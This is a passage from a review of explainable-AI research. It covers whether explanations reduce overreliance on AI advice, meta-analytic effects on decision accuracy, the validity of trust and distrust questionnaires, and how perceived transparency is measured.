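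The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about them, people who saw explanations outperformed people who saw only confidence scores by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot these mistakes themselves and became wary after catching a few. One participant reported ignoring the advice after it led them to two wrong answers.

The researchers found no software that could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so they wrote the explanations by hand, including a supporting argument for every wrong option. Participants who accepted a wrong answer may have been persuaded by skilled human writing, so this is a poor test of software-generated explanations. The beer reviews are better evidence because LIME generated the highlights.

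Participants preferred the better-written explanations, even though those explanations didn't help them more. For beer reviews, 53% found highlights chosen by a researcher useful, compared with 38% for the software's highlights, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Buçinca and colleagues had also warned in 2020 that ratings and simplified stand-in tasks can be misleading about which explanations help people decide.

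### When checking the advice is easy

Explanations may still reduce overreliance in some cases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother. For example, someone checking an explained answer to a reading comprehension question still has to read the passage, which is most of the work. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this accounts for many of the earlier disappointing results.

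Five studies tested the idea by having a total of 731 people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. People who saw explanations followed wrong advice as often as people who saw only the system's answer when the mazes were easy, but less often when they were hard. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

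The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can trace a route and see whether it leads to the exit. A loan officer can't check a recommendation this way, since nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. A chart of the system's reasons lets the officer check whether it read the file correctly, but the advice could still be wrong.

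The strategies that Bansal and colleagues' participants described fit this account. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of people judging reviews said they used them to check the system's reasoning, compared with 2% of people answering the harder logic questions. About 30% of the people judging reviews used the highlights to read faster.

People may also barely read explanations. Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent less than five seconds on the system's explanation in 45% of cases, and 87% missed an instruction hidden in one explanation as an attention test. The system had agreed with everyone's first answer on that question, so they had little reason to keep reading. Participants generally took about twice as long to make their final decision when the system disagreed with them.

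But spending longer on an explanation doesn't guarantee better judgement. Participants spent longest on text explanations. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched to the system's answer in 77% of disagreements when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Across all versions, including the one without explanations, the figures for inexperienced people were 51% and 40%. So with text, they switched far more often but barely distinguished right advice from wrong. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups and need repeating.

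### What happens on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them tested different versions on different people and measured how often people made the right choice between two options. Haag made two comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | SMD (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations vs no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
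| Advice with explanations vs advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people without support, but better than only about 54% of people who get the same kind of advice without explanations. Most of the improvement over having no support therefore probably comes from the advice rather than the explanations. In the beer review experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 would be an improvement of less than half a percentage point.

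Even 0.09 may be too high, because effects were larger in studies more likely to be biased. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included excluding participants after assigning them to groups and giving too little detail about how they were assigned. The SMD for advice with explanations compared with advice alone was 0.05 in studies with low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02).

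Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). The ratings were fairly lenient, because Haag still counted a study as low risk if its only problem was that it had no plan published in advance. In the comparison with no support, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies than in those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could easily be due to chance. So the extra benefit of explanations is much more doubtful than the benefit of explained advice over no support.

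Five unusual results account for much of the variation between the studies. When Haag removed them, I² fell from 50% to 15%, and the SMD hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the studies are therefore consistent with a very small benefit.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The data can't establish Haag's conclusion that explanation type does not systematically affect performance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so counterfactuals could somewhat harm or somewhat help performance.

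The meta-analysis covers accuracy, not reliance, so it can't show why the average benefit is so small. People may ignore explanations, as the short reading times in Spillner and colleagues' study suggest. Explanations may also make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, which Bansal and colleagues' results for beer reviews and logic questions support.

Feedback may make a bigger difference than the type of explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people saw explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the combination did worse than the better partner alone, with a standardised mean difference of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both explanations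 and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none randomly assigned who received it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues' participants got feedback after every item, and they outperformed both the system and people working alone. But this was just as true of those who saw confidence scores without explanations, so feedback didn't make the explanations useful there.

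### Knowing when to hand over a case

Explanations can also change how people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments in which professionals chose whether to make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. They had to choose without seeing the system's answer.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. Some of them first saw charts showing how features such as living space generally affected the system's predictions. Agents who didn't see the charts expected to get within 10% of the price in 54% of cases but managed it in only 11%. Those who saw them expected 44% and managed 14%, so they were less overconfident.

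The charts also raised the share of apartments that agents delegated from 41% to 54%. The average error across all apartments, delegated or kept, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Agents' error on the apartments they kept was 39% lower, apparently because they chose better which ones to keep. When agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an apartment's details, the charts did not make the agents' own predictions more accurate, which suggests that agents had not learned to price apartments better.

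The second experiment involved loan repayments, and its participants worked in finance or insurance. The gains were smaller, with correct predictions rising from 63.2% to 66.0%. Explanations mainly lowered confidence among people who saw little similarity between the system's reasoning and their own. Explanations did not significantly change people's overall estimate of the system's accuracy in either experiment.

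This is some of the best evidence that explanations can improve reliance, but the system in the first experiment was far better than the agents. Its average error would have been €114,000 if it had priced every apartment, so most extra delegation was likely to help. In the second experiment, explanations also lowered people's confidence from 70% to 66% on loans that people usually judged correctly. With a weaker system, that loss of confidence could have led to worse decisions.

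### How well trust ratings predict behaviour

Seeing the charts raised the estate agents' ratings of their trust in the system by 0.93 points on a 7-point scale. This increase accounted for about 31% of the extra delegation, but it did not explain why agents became better at choosing which cases to delegate.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this link by counting how often people changed their answers to follow a system's advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The system's advice was right half the time, and about half the participants also saw feature attributions. On average, each person switched from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times and from a right answer to wrong advice 1.0 times.

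People who rated the system as more competent changed their minds more often, both for the better and for the worse. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with helpful changes and 0.26 with harmful ones, so higher trust was, if anything, more closely linked to harmful changes.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how explanations might lead to harmful switches. In the model, explanations make the system seem more transparent, which increases trust and makes people more inclined to hold the system responsible for the result. Both changes were associated with more harmful switches. The link with responsibility is plausible, since people who hold the system responsible have less reason to check its advice. Once trust and responsibility were accounted for, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches, but this effect was too small to offset the increase through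 the other two.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations do harm overall. Explanations had only a small effect on perceived transparency (a coefficient of 0.19). Their total effect on harmful switches was only about 0.03, where 0 means no effect, calculated by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. People also rated the system after judging all the cars, so those who had often followed it may have rated it more highly to justify doing so.

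Trust ratings and behaviour can move in opposite directions, as they did with the true highlights in Papenmeier's experiment. A bank could still use the ratings as a rough warning that its loan officers may ignore a system or rely on it heavily. To find out whether they rely on it appropriately, the bank would have to test them on past loans with known outcomes, including some on which the system was wrong. It would also need those outcomes to tell whether the system's judgement is better than the officers' own, in which case greater reliance would be an improvement.

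## How well do trust questionnaires measure trust?

Scores on the best-known trust questionnaires differ clearly between a good AI system and an obviously bad one. But researchers often merge trust and distrust into a single score, reword the questions or write their own. As a result, two studies that report a change in trust may not have measured the same thing.

### What makes a questionnaire good

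A questionnaire has to be both reliable, meaning consistent, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Bathroom scales that show 70 kg every morning are reliable, but they aren't valid if the person weighs 62 kg. Researchers usually judge a questionnaire's reliability by whether people who agree strongly with one item also agree with the others. They summarise this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as good.

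A trust questionnaire is valid if it measures trust and not something else, such as liking. No single number establishes this, so researchers check whether scores are higher for a system that deserves trust than for one that doesn't, whether they correlate with other measures of trust but not with unrelated things like mental effort, and whether they predict what people do.

Factor structure is the number of separate qualities behind the answers to a questionnaire. Someone who calls a system dependable will nearly always call it reliable too, so those two items probably reflect one quality, or factor. If the answers to those items are much less closely related to the answer about whether the system is deceptive than to each other, the item about deception may belong to a second factor.

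A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures only one thing. Suppose seven items correlate at 0.7 with one another, five others do the same, and items from different groups correlate at only 0.3. Alpha for all 12 items is still 0.92.

### The two main scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale in 2000, and it has become the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. It has 12 items, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95 in the original work, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of a single dimension.

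In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) recommend a shorter scale of eight items, drawn from earlier questionnaires including Jian's. People rate each item from 1 to 5, and the ratings are combined into a single trust score. Only one item is negative ("I am wary of the AI").

Another item on the Hoffman scale measures whether users find the AI's outputs very predictable. An explanation could raise this rating without increasing trust, as it could for Kizilcec's question on how well learners understood their grading.

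### One respondent, two results

Suppose a loan officer has used a scoring system for a year. It does well with salaried applicants but has badly misjudged several self-employed ones. A colleague started using it this morning. Both fill in the Jian scale:

| Item (shortened) | Experienced officer | New officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 3 | 2 |
| 2. Underhanded | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Makes me suspicious | 6 | 2 |
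| 4. Makes me wary | 7 | 3 |
| 5. Will do harm | 6 | 2 |
| 6. Gives me confidence | 5 | 3 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 3 |
| 10. Reliable | 6 | 3 |
| 11. I can trust it | 5 | 4 |
| 12. Familiar to me | 6 | 1 |
| Single score | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust score (items 6–12) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Distrust score (items 1–5) | 5.0 | 2.2 |

To get the single score, a researcher reverses the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so a 7 for wariness becomes a 1, and then averages all 12 items. Both officers score 4.2, close to the midpoint of 4, so both seem lukewarm. But their separate trust and distrust scores show that the experienced officer has strong reasons both to trust the system and to distrust it, while the new officer doesn't yet have much reason for either. The bank could learn from the experienced officer where the system fails,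 but the new officer mostly needs more time with it.

A single score can also hide the effect of an explanation. For example, an explanation might show officers that the system weighs salaries sensibly but ignores seasonal earnings. If it raises each of the seven trust items by 0.5 points and each of the five distrust items by 0.7, the total gains 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 points and loses 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, so the researcher would report that the explanation had no effect on trust.

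### A test with good and bad systems

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the Jian scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one of which performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot stated, for example, that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, people filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system" in its items.

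| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Scores for good and bad systems differed by at least 1.6 standard deviations. Reliability was high, with an alpha of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. But this was an easy test, because the systems in the videos differed in how well they performed, not in the quality of their explanations, and explanations usually change trust ratings by a few tenths of a point, if at all.

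The single score fit the data less well. To test a factor structure, researchers assume a number of factors, calculate the correlations between items that those factors would produce, and compare these with the observed correlations. Three common measures of fit are the SRMR, which is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed correlations; the RMSEA, which also penalises needless complexity; and the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

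| Version | RMSEA (should be below 0.06) | SRMR (at most 0.08) | CFI (at least 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, one factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Jian, trust and distrust | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Jian, trust and distrust, ten items | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Hoffman, one factor | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The one-factor model fails on all three fit measures. The two-factor model fits much better but still misses the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so the study is stronger evidence against a single trust score than for this exact two-factor model.

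The last two rows come from the study's 2024 preprint, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. The preprint recommends dropping two of the Jian items, wariness and familiarity. Wariness was about equally related to both factors, and familiarity was only weakly related to the other items, which makes sense because people can be very familiar with a bad system. The final paper instead keeps all 12 items and recommends averaging items 1 to 5 for distrust and 6 to 12 for trust. The preprint also reports the fit of the ten-item version for each video separately, and the fit was adequate only for the bad chatbot. The final paper's factor analysis pools all four videos.

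The final paper also moves the results for the Hoffman scale to the supplementary material. The scale performed well, with an alpha of 0.95 and average scores of 3.55 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with the Jian trust items, so the two measure almost the same thing. But the Hoffman scale has no distrust score, so a low result could come from someone who has caught the system making mistakes or from someone who has barely used it.

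### Whether distrust is more than low trust

Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are distinct. In their data, the two scores correlated at −0.70, so they share about half their variation. This correlation is inflated because it combines ratings of good systems, which nearly everyone trusted more and distrusted less, with ratings of bad ones. The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

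Trust and distrust were also related differently to emotion. Positive feelings while watching correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. The correlation with distrust would be about −0.41 if distrust were just the reverse of trust. The researchers draw on older theories that trust lets people act by setting aside what could go wrong, whereas distrust makes them focus on it and protect themselves. Someone might happily let a chatbot write poems but still check every scientific reference it gives.

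Item wording could also explain why trust and distrust appear as two factors, since all the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read and others miss negative words, and either habit can make negative items cluster together. Researchers have found such false factors in questionnaires on usability and website appearance. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their study, but they think theory justifies the distinction. Evidence that distrust scores predict something trust scores don't, such as how often people check a system's answers, would be more convincing.

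*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) still averages all 12 Jian items into a single score. It reports two studies, each with 270 people, who read about systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Scores were much higher for systems that performed well or acted with integrity, and they strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. Alpha was 0.94 in both studies. The paper calls the scale valid and reliable based on these results, although its factor analysis in the first study found two factors.

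For a study of explanations, reporting the two scores separately is safer. It requires no extra questions, and anyone who prefers the single score can still calculate it from the two.

### Missing risk and altered questions

Trust involves a chance of harm, so an experiment in which participants have nothing to lose may measure something else. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found 12 studies with no element of vulnerability. They would call what these studies measured confidence, not trust. A patient may accept a harmless treatment because she sees no reason to refuse, but she needs trust to accept one with serious side effects.

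Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real consequences, such as losing money or having to wait after a wrong decision. Most of the 65 used imaginary ones, like game points or a simulated car accident, which may not feel real. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the situation's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. The validation study by Scharowski and colleagues has a similar weakness. Participants rated the video of the bad car as very risky, but they were only watching it.

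Researchers also change the questionnaires. Among 32 papers that used multi-item questionnaires, Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different ones, and 19 of the papers had altered the original. Eight had cut items, and eight didn't say what they had changed. None had checked whether the altered version was still valid. The problem persists. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looks at how researchers use the Jian scale, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it.

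People judge the same technology differently when it has a different name, so replacing "system" with "AI" in a questionnaire could change the answers. Cutting items can matter more than rewording them. If a researcher drops the five distrust items to save time, the average of the remaining items is a score for trust alone, which isn't comparable with another study's single score from all 12 items.

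*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found that the most common way to measure trust in automated systems was with custom scales, which researchers write themselves. These often consisted of one question about how much the person trusted the system. The review identifies 30 measures of trust. Only 16 are kinds of self-report, and one of those is the catch-all category of custom scales. The others include measures of behaviour and bodily responses, although *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes all 30 as separate scales.

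### Scales for particular uses

Some of the Jian items make little sense for certain systems. For example, a person who asks a chatbot about a rash can hardly judge whether it behaves in an underhanded manner. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a scale specifically for AI-generated health advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They also object that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness, a belief about the system, instead of trust, an attitude towards depending on it. A patient may doubt that a chatbot is trustworthy and still decide to follow its advice.

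A language model wrote 60 candidate items. Software cut them to 28, and ratings from ten experts reduced them to ten, five for trust and five for distrust. One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and one distrust item is about whether following the advice could pose health risks.

To test the scale, the researchers gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days, and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from an AI system, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The two-factor version fitted the data well, although trust and distrust were strongly correlated (−0.79).

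Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, trust on the new scale correlated 0.35 with switching to the advice (95% interval 0.20 to 0.49), compared with 0.24 for the Jian scale (0.09 to 0.39). Kopka and colleagues take this as a sign that a specialised scale explains behaviour better, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the new scale because it uses only that scale's trust items but an overall score for Jian's, whose trust items alone might have correlated more strongly. As in Matschak's experiment with car prices, participants gave their ratings after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings.

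Distrust correlated more weakly with switching (−0.19) than trust did. This result doesn't support measuring distrust separately, at least to predict whether people take advice. Distrust might still predict whether they check the advice first, which this experiment didn't measure.

Researchers have also developed several scales for language models, and they divide trust in different ways:

- *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a six-item scale with two factors, and compares them to the emotional and reasoned sides of trust between colleagues.
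- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes instrumental from relational trust and criticises older scales for concentrating on whether a system works.
- *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an existing 11-item scale that separates human-like trust, which covers good intentions and integrity, from trust in how well the system functions.
- Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, measure how trustworthy people think language models are, which Kopka and colleagues would not count as trust.

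It makes sense to ask users whether a chatbot seems to have good intentions, a question that hardly matters for a program that values houses. But using different questions for different systems makes results harder to compare. The Hoffman scale and the Jian trust items share about 86% of their variation (0.93²), so a finding on one probably holds on the other. The trust items for health advice share only about 45% with the overall Jian score (0.67²). If an explanation raised trust on the health scale but not on the Jian scale, the reason could be the explanation, the medical setting or the questions.

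Converting both results to standardised mean differences wouldn't solve this, because the results would still come from different questions. Pooled estimates such as Atf and Lewis's have the same problem, because they combine studies that measured trust in different ways.

Researchers can avoid most of the loss by using two questionnaires, one specific to the system and one that other studies also use, with its wording unchanged. If the 12 items of the Jian scale are too many to add, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version, which predicted people's intentions to rely on a system in much the same way as the full scale. Three items are too few to measure trust and distrust separately with much precision, so the short version is better suited to repeated checks during a task than to a final assessment of an explanation.

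## Do explanations make a system seem more transparent?

Users usually rate a system as slightly more transparent when it gives explanations, but this often shows only that they noticed the explanations. There is much less evidence on perceived transparency than on trust, and most of it comes from recommender systems, which suggest things like artworks, songs or films.

### What "transparency" refers to

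If a bank publishes the full points table for its scoring system, the system is transparent in the sense that anyone can find out how it works, whether or not they look. Many definitions treat transparency as a property of the system in this way. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, defines transparency as how much information a system provides about its internal workings. Haque and colleagues list transparency among the effects on users, but they also define it as a property of the system, calling a model transparent if it can explain its steps simply.

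A researcher could also treat transparency as the treatment, showing the points table to half of a group of loan officers and hiding it from the rest to see what effect it has on something else. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) uses this design to compare a transparent and an opaque version of software that helps people find arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. People marked arousals 18% more accurately on average with the transparent version, and rated it one to two points higher for usefulness, trust and ease of checking. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), on how chatbots show their sources, also treats transparency as a design choice, and argues that researchers should judge it by how it changes people's judgement and behaviour.

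The researcher can measure perceived transparency by asking the loan officers how clearly they can see how the system reaches its scores. Perceived transparency can be low even when a bank publishes everything, if nobody can follow it, and can be high when a bank publishes very little. Readers can rarely tell from a paper's title which meaning of transparency is intended because, as Zhang and colleagues note, researchers often use transparency, interpretability and explainability interchangeably.

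Using transparency as both the treatment and the outcome of an experiment causes problems. If some participants get a list of the system's reasons and then agree that they can see its reasons, their answer shows that they read the list. Experimenters call this a manipulation check. The check is worth doing because an explanation that nobody noticed can't affect anything else, but it doesn't show that the explanation was true, complete or useful. Transparency ratings are more informative when researchers compare different kinds of disclosure, or when people rate a system without being told anything new.

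### An art recommender with and without reasons

*The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) reports an early experiment that compared different kinds of disclosure in a program that recommends works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users give artworks one to three stars, and the program looks for others with the same features, such as artist, period or theme. Each participant used it to choose six works for a short talk about their own taste in art.

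One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also had a "why?" link under each recommended work, which opened a list of the features that work shared with others they had liked. The third group saw a percentage showing the system's confidence that the work would interest them. The researchers analysed data from 60 of the 82 participants. They excluded people who had received no recommendations or hadn't noticed them, people with technical problems, and anyone in the second group who had never clicked the link.

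| Outcome | No explanation (22 people) | "Why?" link (19) | Confidence percentage (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency, 1–7 (mean) | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Recommended works among the six chosen (median) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, 1–7 (median) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Perceived competence, 1–7 (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Intent to use the system, 1–7 (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The link raised perceived transparency by half a point, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Cramer and colleagues treated this comparison as a manipulation check and tested only for an increase. In a two-sided test, the result would have been borderline significant. The difference is modest given that they had dropped everyone who never opened an explanation, so they were comparing people who had read the reasons with people who were given none.

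The confidence percentages did not raise perceived transparency. They gave users more information about the system but didn't explain why it had picked a work, so showing more information does not always make a system seem more transparent. Some users found the numbers puzzling. One liked a work with a confidence score of 8% and disliked another with a score of 27%.

The researchers also interviewed participants about how the system worked and scored the answers of 21 people from the first two groups. Those with the "why?" link got a larger share of their statements right, with a median score of 9.5 compared with 7.1, apparently out of 10. People's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their scores (0.005). With only 21 people, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.4, but even then it would be risky to use the ratings in place of a test.

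Some people drew false conclusions from true explanations. When a list showed only one or two shared features, a few participants assumed that the museum had labelled the work with no others, though it had labelled many more. Others wrongly thought the system used the written description of each work.

People with the link put significantly more recommended works in their final six. The group with percentages had the same median but did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. The link did not make people more willing to delegate the search for works to the system. Asked to imagine choosing a free print, 10 of the 19 people with the link would have let the system propose three works instead of spending two minutes with a catalogue, compared with 11 of the 22 without it. Trust, perceived competence and intent to use the system did not rise significantly either. The lack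 of a significant rise is weak evidence of no effect, because a study with groups of about 20 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

Across all 60 people, perceived transparency correlated at 0.52 with intent to use the system. This doesn't show that explanations make people want to use the system, since people who liked the recommendations may also have felt that they understood them.

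In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) found that users' opinions of the system's competence were related to one measure of its actual competence only when users could see the reasons for its recommendations. For someone deciding how far to depend on a recommender, an accurate opinion of its competence is more useful than a feeling that the system is transparent.

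### More transparent and no more popular

People may also want more transparency before they use a system than afterwards. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. One version showed a single gauge that filled up and turned green as the text became more positive. The other also coloured each word according to its score, so users could see what was moving the gauge. Both versions used the same model, which scored words one at a time.

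The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept 74. Before using the program, people watched both versions process Latin filler text. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, giving it an average rating of 4.57, compared with 4.24 for the other. One person wrote that seeing how it worked made it seem more reliable. Everyone then used both versions to write about an emotional experience from the past week. Afterwards, they found the two about equally accurate and trustworthy, and half (37 people) said they would choose the coloured words if they used the program again.

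The change of mind is often more about accuracy than transparency. People did not say in advance which version they would prefer, and the researchers never asked them to rate transparency. But many who chose the coloured words did so because they could see what the program was doing, so the extra disclosure was probably noticeable.

Thirteen people who preferred the plain gauge called the colours distracting, although scores on a standard mental workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others had noticed mistakes. One person had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program marked as unimportant. The model was fairly inaccurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, so the colours had many mistakes to reveal.

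About a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge wrongly thought it considered the whole text and not just individual words. Not knowing how it worked, they assumed it was more sophisticated than it was. The coloured words would have corrected this mistake.

In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed students as they used the program. Several objected that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of "I" with low mood. Four of the 12 students couldn't reconcile the colours with the gauge. They expected a text with mostly green words to get a positive score, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The researchers recommend showing a simple explanation first and giving details on request. This would avoid distracting people, but anyone who never asked for details would keep their mistaken beliefs.

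### How researchers ask about transparency

The simplest way to measure perceived transparency is with a single statement. Recommender studies often use "I understood why the items were recommended to me", according to *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency* (Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2022). Cramer and colleagues used two similar statements, one about why the system recommended the artworks and the other about what it based its recommendations on. Both statements begin with "I understand", and in their paper they later call the same score perceived understanding.

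Hellmann and colleagues wanted to cover more than the reason for a recommendation. They started with published lists of questions that users ask about AI and interviews with six people, which gave them 92 candidate statements, and cut these to 34. Then 171 people in the US and UK browsed Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Tripadvisor or Booking, picked something they would actually buy or watch, and rated the statements from 1 to 5. Thirteen statements survived, in four groups:

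| Part | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences" |
| Functionality | 5 | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred" |
| Output | 3 | "I can tell how well the recommendations match my preferences" |
| Interaction | 2 | "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations" |

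The four-part structure fitted the answers well (RMSEA 0.050, SRMR 0.047, CFI 0.975), and each part shared more variation with its own statements than with ratings of trust, satisfaction and the like. But the researchers chose the final statements and tested the fit on the same 171 people, which makes the fit look better than it would in a new sample. They also did not vary what the services disclosed or test what people knew. Only four of the 13 statements are about whether the system provided information, and the other nine are about what the user understands, knows or can tell, so a high total score is hard to distinguish from perceived understanding.

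The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale measures transparency together with understandability and predictability. It has six items, two for each, which people answer from 1 to 6. The scale adapts the idea of situation awareness, which is how well someone operating an automated system perceives what is going on, understands it and can predict what comes next. Schrills and Franke (2023) used it in *How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?* to study automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes.

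Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, tested the scale on 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 users of Spotify. Answers were very consistent in both groups (alpha of 0.93 and 0.91, respectively). Among the Spotify users, scores correlated at 0.30 with trust and 0.62 with a measure taken from Hellmann and colleagues. Neither this study nor Hellmann's varied how much the systems disclosed, so we can't tell from these data whether disclosing more would raise scores.

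The Spotify users also filled in a plain-language version of the scale in the same session. Scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.52, which means they shared just over a quarter of their variation. Differences in wording may explain this. One item in the German original is about whether users could recognise the information that the system was able to collect. Its plain-language counterpart is "I have access to the same information as the system", which is a much stronger claim. (The paper prints identical English items for both versions, probably by mistake.) Schrills and colleagues suspect that items starting with "I" also lead people to rate themselves. People who enjoy technology scored higher on the plain version, while the original showed no significant link.

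*Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents a newer questionnaire that asks people how much transparency they want as well as how much they see. Each item, such as how the product works or what personal data it uses, appears twice, once after "It seems transparent to me" and once after "It should be transparent to me". In the first of three studies, 191 people rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. Comparing the two scores helps to interpret a low rating, because few people may want to know how a washing machine decides when to stop. Hein and colleagues warn that the scales can't establish whether a product is actually transparent, and that users who don't understand a product may not feel that anything is missing.

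### Whether ratings follow what a system discloses

How transparent a system seems depends partly on what it discloses. In the art experiment, people found the system more transparent when it gave reasons, but not when it gave percentages. Hellmann and colleagues found that people who thought a service's explanations were good gave it higher scores for functionality and, to a smaller extent, input.

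The output score, which covers how well people said they understood why an item suited them, also tended to be higher when they liked the explanations (a correlation of 0.38). But this link disappeared in a statistical model that took other ratings into account, where the output score was most strongly linked to how accurate people found the recommendations (a coefficient of 0.45). People may feel that a film they like needs no explanation, and may find a bad suggestion puzzling even when the service explains it well. Similarly, Papenmeier's participants called the least accurate system less predictable than the best one, although the two were equally easy to predict. A developer could therefore raise this part of the score by improving the recommendations, without disclosing anything. However, these are correlations between opinions that people gave in one sitting, so a general liking for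 Netflix could have raised all the ratings.

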